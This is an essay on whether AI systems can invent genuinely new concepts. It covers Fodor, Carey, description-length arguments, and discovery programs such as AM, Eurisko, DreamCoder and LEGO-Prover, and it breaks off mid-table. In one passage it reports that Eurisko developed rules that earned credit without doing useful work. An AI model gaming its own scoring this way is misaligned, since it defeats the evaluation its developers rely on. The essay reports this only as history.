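Suppose an experimenter calls only some shapes "daxes", and a learner has to work out the rule. The learner tries "red", then "small", and then finds that "small or red" fits every case. The learner has discovered what "dax" means, but only by combining the concepts *small*, *red* and *or*, which it already had. A concept that no such combination can express will never be among the learner's hypotheses, so the learner cannot arrive at it by testing them. Fodor concluded that learning cannot increase a language's expressive power, meaning the range of things it can state.

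Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace how the argument grew. In 1981, Fodor added that most everyday concepts, even that of a carburettor, cannot be built from simpler ones and so would have to be innate. He admitted that he was not convinced. By 2008 he thought that even *green or triangular* could not be learned, because a learner needs that concept to state the hypothesis.

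Fodor's argument carries over to neural networks. A network's design fixes the possible settings of its weights before training, and training only picks one. A large enough untrained network already "has" chess, because it would play well with some setting of its weights, but only in the sense that a blank notebook "has" every novel short enough to fit in it. The argument is about which settings exist and doesn't address which of them training will find.

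Deigan denies that a learner who thinks a hypothesis must already have the concept. He compares the learner to a statistics student who randomly draws ball number 58 from a bag of 10,000 without having the ability to draw that particular ball. Many models of human learning generate hypotheses at random, so a learner could think of a hypothesis by chance, test it, and only afterwards be able to think it reliably.

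Language models normally choose their words partly at random too. If a model wrote a workable definition of i in one attempt out of a million, and a verifier rewarded that attempt, training could turn the accident into an ability. Rule and Piantadosi point out that this reply does not apply to a learner that generates hypotheses without randomness.

### Carey: symbols that come before their meanings

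The psychologist Susan Carey accepts that learning involves testing hypotheses, but denies that the learner must be able to state them at the outset. In a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, the learner first acquires symbols whose meanings are mostly missing, and fills them in later. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, describes how children come to understand whole numbers:

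- A child memorises "one, two, three, four…" as a list of sounds in a fixed order. At first the list has no more meaning than "a, b, c, d".
- From about the age of two to three and a half, the child slowly learns to apply "one", "two", "three" and "four" to small groups of things.
- The child notices that moving one word along the list matches adding one thing to the group, and concludes that this holds for every word on the list.

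The learner built "small or red" from concepts it already had, but the child came to understand "seven" without doing this. The memorised list already contained the word "seven", which served as a placeholder until the child grasped the concept.

Scientists have to invent their own placeholders. Johannes Kepler coined *vis motrix* for whatever the sun does to make the planets move, and filled in its properties over several years by comparing it with light and magnetism. Carey regards it as the ancestor of Newton's gravity. Bombelli's *più di meno* also fits her description of a placeholder, since he had rules for calculating with it long before anyone could say what it was.

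The philosopher Georges Rey objects that bootstrapping only brings into use what the child could already have expressed. Fractions support his objection, because pairs of whole numbers can stand for them, so a child who knows only whole numbers already has, in a broad sense, the means to express them. Carey counts fractions as a gain in expressive power, because that child has no number between 0 and 1. Carey (2014) replied to Rey that the broad sense of having a concept is "unproblematic, but empty". If having a concept means only that some process could produce it later, then everybody has every concept at birth, which even Fodor's opponents can accept.

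Her account leaves a problem for anyone who wants to build such a system. Children get their placeholders from adults, and a language model gets a great many from its training text, but Kepler and Bombelli had to decide for themselves that a new symbol was worth having.

### From what a language can express to what a search can reach

Rule and Piantadosi answer Fodor differently. Some languages are universal, meaning they can express any computation a computer can perform. Ordinary programming languages are universal if memory is unlimited, and so are some systems with only a few rules. If thinking is a kind of computation, a learner with a universal language already has all the expressive power it could gain. Fodor would then be right that learning adds no expressive power, but it could still add other things.

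Set theory is not a clear counterexample, even though no definition in ordinary arithmetic can replace its axioms. A program can list the theorems of set theory without anyone accepting those axioms. A universal language can express the rules of set theory without providing a reason to adopt them.

The useful question is therefore which programs a learner can reach. One way to make this precise is description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given language. A learner that prefers short hypotheses can give each hypothesis h a starting weight, or prior, of

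P(h) = 2^(−|h|)

where |h| is the length of h in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight. (The weights add up to at most 1, provided that no hypothesis is the beginning of another.)

Suppose that a program contains the same 20-bit pattern 10 times. Writing it out every time takes 10 × 20 = 200 bits. The programmer could instead use 25 bits to define a name for the pattern, and then 3 bits each time the name appears. That takes 25 + 10 × 3 = 55 bits, so the prior of the shorter version is 2¹⁴⁵ times as large. Defining a name shortens the program if the pattern appears at least twice (31 bits instead of 40 for two uses), but lengthens it if the pattern appears only once (28 bits instead of 20).

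The saving matters most when a system searches for programs. There are about 10⁶⁰ strings of 200 bits, far too many to try, and still 36 million billion strings of 55 bits. But if the system has kept the definition from an earlier problem, a new program that uses it ten times needs only 30 bits, and an ordinary computer can search the roughly one billion strings of that length. The language could already express the program, but the definition makes it practical to find. Library learning systems such as DreamCoder depend on this effect.

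Rule and Piantadosi show that definitions can extend what a learner with limited resources can express. A mind that can combine at most five symbols cannot form a concept that needs six. But if it names two groups of three symbols each, it can form the concept by combining the two names. Fodor conceded something similar, but he considered such limits theoretically uninteresting and preferred to discuss minds with unlimited resources, which no actual AI system has.

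These limits also suggest that having a concept is a matter of degree. If specifying a concept c takes T(c) bits in total, and a learner needs R(c) of them from outside before it can use the concept, then Rule and Piantadosi define how far the learner possesses it as

T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate this with a word processor and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display the book, but a typist has to supply nearly all of those bits. If the program has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the typist has to supply only about 57 bits, enough to press the buttons in the right order.

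The result can also be negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people may be so used to Newton's ideas of space and time that relativity takes more information to learn than to state. The model of 1500 might have the same difficulty with i, which is quick to define but ruled out by its training texts.

Description length is a limited guide. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no program can calculate this for every object. Asvin G. adds that Kolmogorov complexity leaves out how to find the short description. In the worked example, somebody still has to notice that the same 20-bit sequence repeats.

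### A threshold for accepting a new concept

Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, turns this trade-off into a rule for when a learner should add a concept. In his model, a learner's concepts are the dimensions along which it can describe experience. Each experience is a point, and whatever the existing dimensions cannot describe is left over as a residual. Every dimension costs a fixed amount λ. The learner accepts a new one if and only if the total drop in error exceeds that cost:

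Σ [ℓ(‖r(u)‖²) − ℓ(‖r′(u)‖²)] > λ

The sum runs over all experiences u. The residuals before and after the change are r(u) and r′(u), and ℓ converts the size of an error into a penalty. In the simplest case, the penalty is the squared error.

For instance, suppose a learner that can describe only horizontal position is given the points (3, 4) and (1, 2). It misses the vertical parts, 4 and 2. Adding a vertical dimension would remove both errors and reduce the total squared error by 4² + 2² = 20, so the learner should add it if λ is less than 20. If there were no residual, a new dimension could not reduce the error, so the learner would have no reason to add one.

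The rule that a learner should go by errors in its data fits Bombelli's case fairly well, since his cubic had a known root that Cardano's formula could not produce. It does not fit non-Euclidean geometry. Euclid's geometry agreed with every measurement available in 1830, so a learner following the rule would have rejected Lobachevsky's.

This model also counts imagined experiences. Removing an error of 2 from one experience gives a benefit of only 4, but two imagined copies raise the benefit to 12, which could cross the threshold. This is a weakness, because the copies contain no new evidence, and a learner could use them to justify any dimension that reduced its error even slightly. The model also does not answer Fodor's argument. The point (3, 4) has a second coordinate before the learner has any concept of vertical position, so the possible new dimensions are there from the start. Amornbunchornvej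 presents the rule as a standard for rational change and does not claim that language models follow it.

### Interpolation and the information in the data

A more popular argument concerns data instead of hypotheses. In its fullest form, it has these steps:

1. A trained model is a summary of its training data.
2. Its outputs can therefore only fill in gaps between examples it has seen, which is called interpolation.
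3. Running the model for longer does not help, because computation cannot add information to data.
4. So if the data lacked a concept, the outputs will lack it too.

The claim that a learned system can only interpolate depends on what counts as lying between its training examples. If the examples are sentences about numbers, then i, the square root of −1, does not lie between any of them. But a model also learns procedures, such as multiplying out brackets. Bombelli applied that procedure to √−121, which no earlier example had contained, and produced a new kind of calculation.

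In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) describe a formal version of the argument by Avestimehr and colleagues. A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. If retraining never enlarges the support, a system working alone cannot discover anything outside it. The argument is sound, but a language model's support already includes any text that fits in its context. The obstacle is again reachability, because the probability of a particular text may be far too small for the model ever to produce it.

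The claim about information rests on a theorem from Claude Shannon's information theory. If a program calculates Z from Y alone, Z cannot contain more information about anything else than Y does. Shannon's measure does not account for the work of calculation. Somebody who knows the number 8,051 has, in Shannon's sense, full information about its prime factors, because the number determines them, but most people still have to calculate to find that they are 83 and 97.

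Asvin G. therefore separates Shannon information from changes in belief. When a mathematician checks a special case of a conjecture, the result has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, because the axioms already determine it. But she is uncertain whether the conjecture is true. If the check raises her confidence from 50% to 95%, her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits, so she has learned a good deal from a calculation that added no data.

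A learned system can gain from checking in the same way. If one attempt in a thousand at a problem succeeds, a verdict of "correct" carries about 10 bits of information, and a verdict of "wrong" carries almost none. A proof checker's verdicts follow from axioms the system may already have, so they change the probabilities it assigns without adding Shannon information. A laboratory experiment can do both. A system trained on either kind of result is no longer just a summary of human text.

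One premise that often accompanies this argument is now out of date. Asvin G. wrote that AI systems were not yet proving deep theorems, but AI has since produced such proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Models can thus reach important truths that no text contained, but this does not show that they formed new concepts to do so. Asvin G. had imagined a 10,000-page computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that offered no reusable ideas.

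### Einstein's lift and the missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack abduction, one of three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. Induction finds a rule by generalising from many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising, even if it has happened only once.

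Zahavy's test case is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein's special theory of 1905 held that the laws of physics, including the speed of light, are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. It did not cover acceleration or gravity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor catches up with all of them at the same moment, so they appear to fall together whatever their mass, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same within a small region, which is known as the equivalence principle.

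It took him eight more years to turn the principle into a theory. His friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces that had grown out of Riemann's work. In 1913 they came very close to the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein returned to the approach in 1915 and presented the final equations that November:

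R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it.

Zahavy argues from this history as follows:

1. Induction could not have produced the theory, because the data gave no reason to look for it. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all objects fall alike, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet.
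2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because the equivalence principle was one of the premises.
3. Einstein must therefore have used abduction, and he did so by simulating what a person in the box would feel.
4. Language models manipulate words without any physical experience behind them, so they cannot make this jump.

The premise that there was no error to correct is too strong. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy grants that an AI system could detect such contradictions, much as it finds bugs in code, but says that detecting a contradiction is easier than choosing the axioms that remove it. He also expects a system that favours short descriptions to add a planet to Newton's theory rather than move to curved space, because curved space makes everything more complicated at first. That is a good objection to a system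 that accepts only immediate improvements, but it doesn't apply to one that can temporarily accept a longer description.

It is also doubtful that Einstein needed bodily sensation. He had never floated in a box in empty space. In a box with acceleration a, an object released at height h above the floor is at height

h − ½at²

after t seconds. On Earth the formula is h − ½gt², where g is the strength of gravity. Neither formula contains the object's mass. Anyone who knows Newton's mechanics can derive both of them on paper, and so can a program. The decisive step was to treat the resemblance as a fact about nature. Lambert noticed a comparable resemblance between the acute case and an imaginary sphere and did not take that step, and it is hard to see how a sensation would have helped him.

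Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which is good evidence about how he worked. But one discovery shows only that new concepts can be formed this way. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and suggests that a mathematician explores an abstract landscape instead of a physical one. The argument from bodily experience therefore does not apply to the mathematical concepts i or ω.

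The argument also does not apply to every learned system. Zahavy proposes a world model as the remedy, meaning a program that has learned to simulate an environment in which an agent can act, and gives DeepMind's Genie as an example. World models are learned systems too, so if he is right about the remedy, a learned system could make the jump even though one trained only on text could not.

Zahavy also doubts that language models could invent new physics when they struggle to work out the rules of basic arithmetic. That premise is out of date after the mathematical results of 2026. Those results are less relevant to his main claim, because he already expected AI to master deduction. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. Withheld-concept tests could examine whether a model can find those assumptions itself.

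### Frozen weights and daydreaming

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern (2025) tries to explain why no chatbot seemed to have made a major breakthrough, even though chatbots held more knowledge than any person and tens of millions of people had made serious use of them. Gwern suggests two reasons. The first is that a model with frozen weights cannot learn from its work. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who cannot form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. The second is that a language model computes only when someone calls it, whereas people keep thinking in the background, even while resting or asleep, and sometimes have ideas unrelated to what they were doing.

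The premise that there had been no breakthroughs no longer holds, given results in 2026. A narrower puzzle could remain if those breakthroughs relied on existing concepts.

Neither of the missing abilities is a permanent feature of learned systems. Developers can keep training a model during use, as Gwern acknowledges, and the essay proposes a way to supply the background thinking as well:

1. A program picks two stored facts or ideas at random.
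2. A language model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second call to a model acts as a critic, scoring the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program stores good results, which can then become ingredients for later combinations.

The main drawback of combining stored ideas is cost, because almost all combinations are useless. A store of 1,000 ideas contains 499,500 pairs, and a store of a million contains about 500 billion. Gwern estimates, using people as a rough guide, that background thinking might cost up to 20 times as much as directed work. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, but developers might, because they could use the insights to train cheaper models.

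The loop is well suited to what Boden calls combinational creativity. It might soon combine "square root" with "negative number". But a critic whose training data ended in 1500 would probably score the idea of a number whose square is −1 high for novelty and very low for coherence, and the program would discard it. More background thinking does not help if the critic scores every idea by the old rules.

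### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang treat the critic's problem as one of two obstacles to open-ended discovery. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing new basic terms and keeping them in use. The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of telling whether a new term is worth keeping when no existing test can measure its value.

They define a useful new term with the help of description length. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a fixed search budget, and count it as infinite if the system finds none. Let L′(f) be the same length after the system has added a new term π, which itself costs L(π) bits. The new term is useful for a family of tasks if it meets two conditions:

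- **It pays for itself:** L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), where the sums run over the whole family.
- **It extends what is feasible:** at least some tasks that the system could not solve within the budget become solvable.

In the earlier example, 25 + 30 is less than 200, so the definition reduces the total. Storing the definition also makes a previously hopeless search feasible within a budget of a trillion attempts.

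But taken literally, the conditions don't work well together. An unsolvable task has infinite length, so if any task is unsolvable without the new term, the right side of the inequality is infinite. Even a clumsy term then passes if it makes every task solvable. If one task remains unsolvable with the term, both sides are infinite, so a useful term can fail. Comparing lengths only for tasks that are solvable both with and without the term would avoid this.

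Cao and Yang ask whether a model trained without any mathematics could form the concept of number from seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people. They assert that no current system could. This claim is empirical, and supporting it requires experiments that withhold the concept from the training data.

The verifier gap is mild when people know what success would look like but must wait a long time to observe it, as with a drug that needs years of trials. It is severe when people cannot state the tasks that would show a concept's value until they have the concept. In 1850, for example, nobody could have tested transfinite numbers by their usefulness for describing closed sets that take infinitely many rounds to analyse.

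Cao and Yang use the two gaps to rank AI systems by how much their designers have fixed in advance:

| Level | Vocabulary | Test of success | Examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Fixed | No automatic loop of testing and improvement | Ordinary chatbots |
| L1 | Fixed | Fixed, but the system uses it to improve its attempts | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | The system can add some terms of its own | Supplied from outside | DreamCoder |
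| L3 | The system invents and keeps new terms across many fields | The system revises its own tests | None |

In July 2026, the top level was described as empty. Proving a famous conjecture does not by itself place a system at that level, because people had already stated the conjecture and the standards of proof.

But a system may not need to be at the top level to form a new concept. Bombelli worked on a known type of equation and could check his answer against a root he already knew, which seems closer to L2 than L3. The levels also describe how people set up a system rather than what it does. AlphaEvolve-style systems count as L1 because their designers supply the language and the test. A theorem-proving system with the same setup can still write a new definition in Lean.

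The severe form of the verifier gap is a real difficulty, but mathematicians did not overcome it alone either. Saccheri's theorems had no major use until Poincaré found one about 150 years later, and in the meantime other people preserved and extended them. Cao and Yang recommend that groups of AI systems similarly keep apparently useless concepts long enough to find out whether they matter. They suggest judging each concept provisionally by whether it shortens descriptions or improves predictions on new data, and later by whether removing it makes the system worse at its tasks.

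Such provisional scores can be wrong. Eurisko, an early discovery program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, ended up with some rules that earned credit without doing useful work. Cao and Yang therefore want systems to correct their scores whenever real results arrive. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply some of those results by showing within seconds whether a new definition has made a proof possible, but it cannot show whether the definition will matter for other problems.

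## Programs built to define their own concepts

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs whose main output is new definitions. Such a program needs a starting vocabulary and a way to tell promising definitions from useless ones. These same two needs underlie Cao and Yang's vocabulary gap and verifier gap. In practice, people have met much of both needs by hand, so a program's list of rediscovered concepts is hard to interpret without knowing what its designers gave it.

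### AM's route to the prime numbers

The first famous program of this kind was AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford University. According to Lenat's *AM* (1976), the program started with 115 concepts from the elementary theory of finite sets, such as sets, lists, equality, union and the composition of two operations. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on. Most slots were blank at first.

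AM's only activity was to fill in slots, which sometimes meant creating a new concept. About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, proposed tasks, carried them out and rated the results. AM always turned next to the task with the highest rating. Three of its rules were roughly these:

- If a concept has very few examples, try to generalise it.
- If some but not most examples of one concept are also examples of another, define a new concept for the overlap.
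- If a function gives values that can be put in order, define a new concept for the things that get extreme values.

Rules like these took AM from sets to prime numbers:

1. AM generated pairs of collections at random and found that very few were equal, so it tried to generalise equality.
2. In Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Dropping the condition on the first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length.
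3. A rule called Canonize looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal. Replacing every item with the symbol T does this, since (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T). Lenat named these rows of Ts "numbers".
4. Operations on collections, restricted to rows of Ts, became arithmetic. Joining two rows, for example, is addition. AM arrived at multiplication in four different ways, which raised its rating.
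5. Reversing multiplication gave factors and divisors.
6. The rule about extreme values then suggested numbers with very few divisors. AM found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 examples with two divisors and 11 with three.

All 11 numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. For example, 49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, and 7 has only 1 and 7. AM calculated that this was very unlikely to be a coincidence and raised the rating of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then named them "primes". AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

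The concept of a prime is a definitional extension, because "prime" is short for "number with two divisors". AM came closest to an ontological leap when it moved from lists to numbers by treating all lists of the same length as one thing, much as mathematicians build fractions out of pairs of whole numbers.

Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who rebuilt part of the program, was less impressed by this step. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) explains that AM used Canonize only once. The rule could recognise a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing items, but could do nothing further with the rows of Ts it produced. Those rows were just a special kind of list until Lenat named them. Haase concluded that a discovery program needs "closure", the ability to feed the concepts it forms back into the process that formed them.

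### Where AM ran dry

AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged some 130 acceptable and about two dozen significant, and called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". One of the best, which was new to him, was the set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined these numbers in 1915.

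AM's progress stopped a few levels above its starting concepts. It isolated the numbers that have no whole-number square root, but never came close to fractions, let alone irrational numbers. It conjectured that no set is a member of itself, but got nowhere near Cantor's diagonal argument. When Lenat added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, AM found parallel lines and similar triangles before stopping again.

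Lenat blamed AM's limits on its heuristics. The rules he wrote suited sets, but AM had few rules specific to the concepts it had made itself, so it had to investigate numbers with rules meant for objects in general. It also could not write good new rules, because heuristics are mostly "compiled hindsight". Lenat suggested that Bolyai and Lobachevsky had in effect invented the heuristic that a system that contradicts intuition may still be consistent and worth studying. AM did not have this heuristic and had no way to find it.

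It is hard to say how much of AM's success came from its heuristics. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" and used the program as an example of a wider problem in AI research, where people build impressive programs without stating clearly how they work. Lenat himself admitted in his thesis that many heuristics were interwoven in large pieces of code, which made it difficult to measure what each one contributed. He did test other changes, and found that giving every starting concept the same rating made AM noticeably worse but did not stop it. Removing the concept of equality kept it from reaching numbers.

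Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures, though Lenat did propose an explanation.

### Lisp, Eurisko and HR

Lenat argued in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had really been a program for modifying small pieces of Lisp code. Each concept had a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it, and AM made new concepts by changing these programs. Lisp has deep connections with mathematics, so a small change to a mathematical definition written in Lisp often gives another meaningful definition. For instance, one of AM's operations made both inputs of a function the same, which turned x × y into x × x (squaring) and x + y into x + x (doubling).

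Lenat then made the same kinds of change to the heuristics, and almost always got useless or harmful rules, because heuristics had no comparable connection with Lisp. For his next program, Eurisko, he designed a language that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, so that changing one slot usually produced another sensible rule. Lenat and Brown concluded more generally, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, that representation has a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories. This makes Lisp one of the most important things people supplied to AM, although it is not among the 115 concepts.

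Unlike AM, Eurisko could also test ideas against something other than its own ratings. One of its eight fields was designing fleets for the war game Traveller. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own* describes how the program simulated battles, adjusted its fleets and tried again. After the battles showed how cheaply armour could protect a ship against energy guns, the worth of the concept "energy gun" fell from 500 to 100. Eurisko was less successful at changing itself. Lenat had written its control program in a form it could modify, but he reported that its modifications always caused bugs.

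In mathematics, proofs and counterexamples can provide an outside test. Simon Colton used both in HR, a program he developed at the University of Edinburgh from the late 1990s and named after G. H. Hardy and Ramanujan. HR built new concepts with a small set of general rules, such as counting, combining and negating. For example, it could count a number's divisors, then check whether that count was itself a divisor. The number 9 passes because it has three divisors and 3 divides 9, but 10 fails because it has four. Colton called the numbers that pass "refactorable" and later found that two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990.

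HR sent its conjectures to one program that looked for proofs and another that looked for counterexamples. It could use the results, along with measures such as simplicity and novelty, to rate concepts. But Colton chose those measures, and users could decide how much each one counted.

### Inventing a predicate

AM and HR explored without a definite task. In inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, a program is given some facts and some examples of a target relation, and has to find logical rules that account for the examples. A predicate is a property or relation, such as "is the mother of". In predicate invention, the program adds a predicate that appears in neither the facts nor the examples.

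Suppose that the facts state who is whose mother or father, and the target is "grandparent". Without a new predicate, the program needs four rules: a grandparent is a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother or a father's father. With an invented predicate p, it needs only three:

- p(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)
- p(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
- grandparent(X, Y) if p(X, Z) and p(Z, Y)

Here mother(X, Y) means that X is the mother of Y. The predicate p means "parent", although the program does not give it that name. Using p saves only one rule here, but defining great-grandparents would take eight rules without p and only one more with it.

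Many systems find such rules by filling in templates. The third rule above fits the template

P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)

where P, Q and R can stand for any known or invented predicate. The program tries different fillings until its rules cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and it usually prefers the shortest set of rules. The designers thus supply the facts, the templates and the examples, and the examples decide which inventions survive.

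An invented predicate can be an abbreviation, as "parent" is for "mother or father", but it can also be defined in terms of itself. For example, an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Replacing "ancestor" with this definition never removes the word, and a finite list of rules about parents, grandparents and so on would leave out more distant ancestors. The program still stays within its language, because the designers chose one that allows rules to refer to themselves.

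### DreamCoder's growing library

Predicate invention helps most when a program can use its inventions again in later tasks. DreamCoder, a program synthesis system described by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) in *DreamCoder*, does this by library learning. It starts with a few basic functions and a set of tasks, each specified by a few examples, such as unsorted lists with their sorted versions. It then repeats three phases:

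1. **Wake.** DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network looks at each task's examples and predicts which functions are likely to help, and the search tries the most probable programs first.
2. **Abstraction.** It compares the programs it found, looks for parts that they share, and saves the most useful ones as new functions in its library.
3. **Dreaming.** It generates random programs from the enlarged library, runs them to create practice tasks, and trains the network to predict the program from the task. It also trains the network on tasks it has already solved.

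In the wake phase, the best program ρ for a task x is the one that maximises

P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L)

where L is the library. For tasks with exact answers, the first factor is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 if it does not. The second is higher for programs that are shorter when written with the library's functions. The abstraction phase then looks for the library that minimises a total description length:

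bits(L) + Σ bits(shortest rewriting of each task's program using L)

A new function therefore has to pay for itself across all the programs.

The parts that programs share can be hard to see in their code. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Both work through the list item by item, but in the basic language this shared procedure is mixed in with the code for doubling or subtracting. DreamCoder therefore considers many equivalent ways of rewriting each program. In one example, it stored about 10¹⁴ rewritings in a structure with a million nodes. From these it extracted "map", the general function that applies any operation to every item in a list. Programmers regard map as a basic tool of functional programming.

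New functions make programs shorter, but they also give the search more options at each step. Suppose a language has 10 functions and the solution to a task is a sequence of 32 function calls, so the search faces 10³² possible sequences. With 20 more functions in the library, the solution might need only five calls, which leaves 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible sequences. If the network can narrow the 30 options at each step to five, only 3,125 sequences remain.

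Working on 109 tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a library of about 20 functions, including one that finds the nth largest number in a list. Its sorting program used this function to pick the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the basic functions, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

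The DreamCoder paper also reports that the system rediscovered the basics of vector algebra and several laws of physics, including Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law for electric charges. But people had chosen the laws, picked out the relevant quantities and generated the examples, so DreamCoder only had to find formulas that fit the examples. It contributed the vocabulary that made those formulas short enough to find.

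Every function in DreamCoder's library can be expanded back into the basic functions it started with. DreamCoder is therefore good evidence that a program can make it practical to find concepts its language could already express. It gives no evidence about concepts like the imaginary number i, which required people to drop the rule that no number has a negative square.

### Do language models use the libraries they build?

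Language models seem well suited to library learning, since they can write functions and lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) and give them sensible names. They have also learned what meaningful definitions look like in many fields, so they may not depend on a single well-chosen language as AM did. LEGO-Prover, one of the best-known attempts, turns proofs in ordinary English into proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant. One part writes the proofs with help from lemmas it retrieves from a library, while another proves new lemmas and tries to make old ones more general.

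*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reports that lemma reuse was very uncommon in LEGO-Prover's published logs and that no lemma was reused more than once. It also examines TroVE, a system that builds a library of Python functions, and concludes that reuse contributed little to either system's gains.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, followed this up by running LEGO-Prover with newer models on miniF2F, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. In three runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the system produced 189 successful proofs, and its prompts had included 583 different lemmas. Thirteen of the proofs contained one of these lemmas word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. One lemma's name appeared in a second proof, in a faulty step that other software then replaced.

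A lemma might still help if LEGO-Prover adapted it, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also measured how many of a lemma's words would have to change for it to appear in a proof. By this measure, the lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved influenced individual proofs, but they were no more likely than unretrieved lemmas to resemble parts of two proofs.

With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover did little better than a simpler method without a library when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave both the same budget. LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. LEGO-Prover had seemed to work because it solved 29.3% when both methods had the same number of attempts, but each of its attempts cost about six times as much. With GPT-4o mini, the simpler method was ahead even with the same number of attempts.

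These experiments leave open whether language models can build useful libraries. Competition problems may share few lemmas, whereas DreamCoder's tasks had many parts in common, and the models tested are well behind those of late 2026. But the experiments do show why a list of saved definitions is weak evidence of new concepts. A better test is to remove the library, keep the computing power the same, and see whether the system performs worse.

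### An attempt to rediscover homology

Systems that learn libraries get their tasks from people. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that poses its own conjectures and tries to prove them. They tested it on homology, a concept that grew out of Euler's formula for solids.

On surfaces made of triangles, as on Euler's graphs, V − E + F (points minus edges plus triangles) is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a ring. Homology explains the difference with the help of two tables of numbers, or matrices. The matrix ∂₁ records which points each edge joins, and ∂₂ records which edges surround each triangle. A matrix's rank is the number of its columns that are independent of each other, and its nullity is the number of columns minus the rank. Mathematicians define three numbers from these:

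- b₀ = V − rank(∂₁), which counts the separate pieces of the surface;
- b₁ = nullity(∂₁) − rank(∂₂), which counts independent loops that do not enclose a patch of the surface;
- b₂ = nullity(∂₂), which for these surfaces counts the pieces that have a consistent inside and outside.

A sphere has b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1. A ring has b₁ = 2, because one loop can run around the ring and another around its tube. In general,

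V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂

which gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the sphere and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the ring. The proof is short. The rank and nullity of ∂₁ add up to its number of columns, E, and those of ∂₂ add up to F. Substituting the three definitions into the right-hand side therefore gives V − E + F.

In the system, two learned agents play against each other. The conjecturing agent controls a program that searches for formulas to fit data. It first finds short equations that hold for some of the surfaces, then joins them into a statement with "and", "not" and "implies". The sceptical agent decides how much weight each surface gets, so it can bring in counterexamples. Ordinary code translates each statement into Lean, and a prover returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 otherwise. The round ends when the prover proves a statement that passes some checks to rule out trivial ones, or after 50 steps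 if that doesn't happen. In the first case, the conjecturing agent gets a large reward and its opponent gets an equal penalty. The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran the full system and several reduced versions on spheres and rings. They counted how often the statements contained V − E + F or b₁, written out in terms of the given quantities:

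| Version | Statements with V − E + F | Statements with b₁ | Proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
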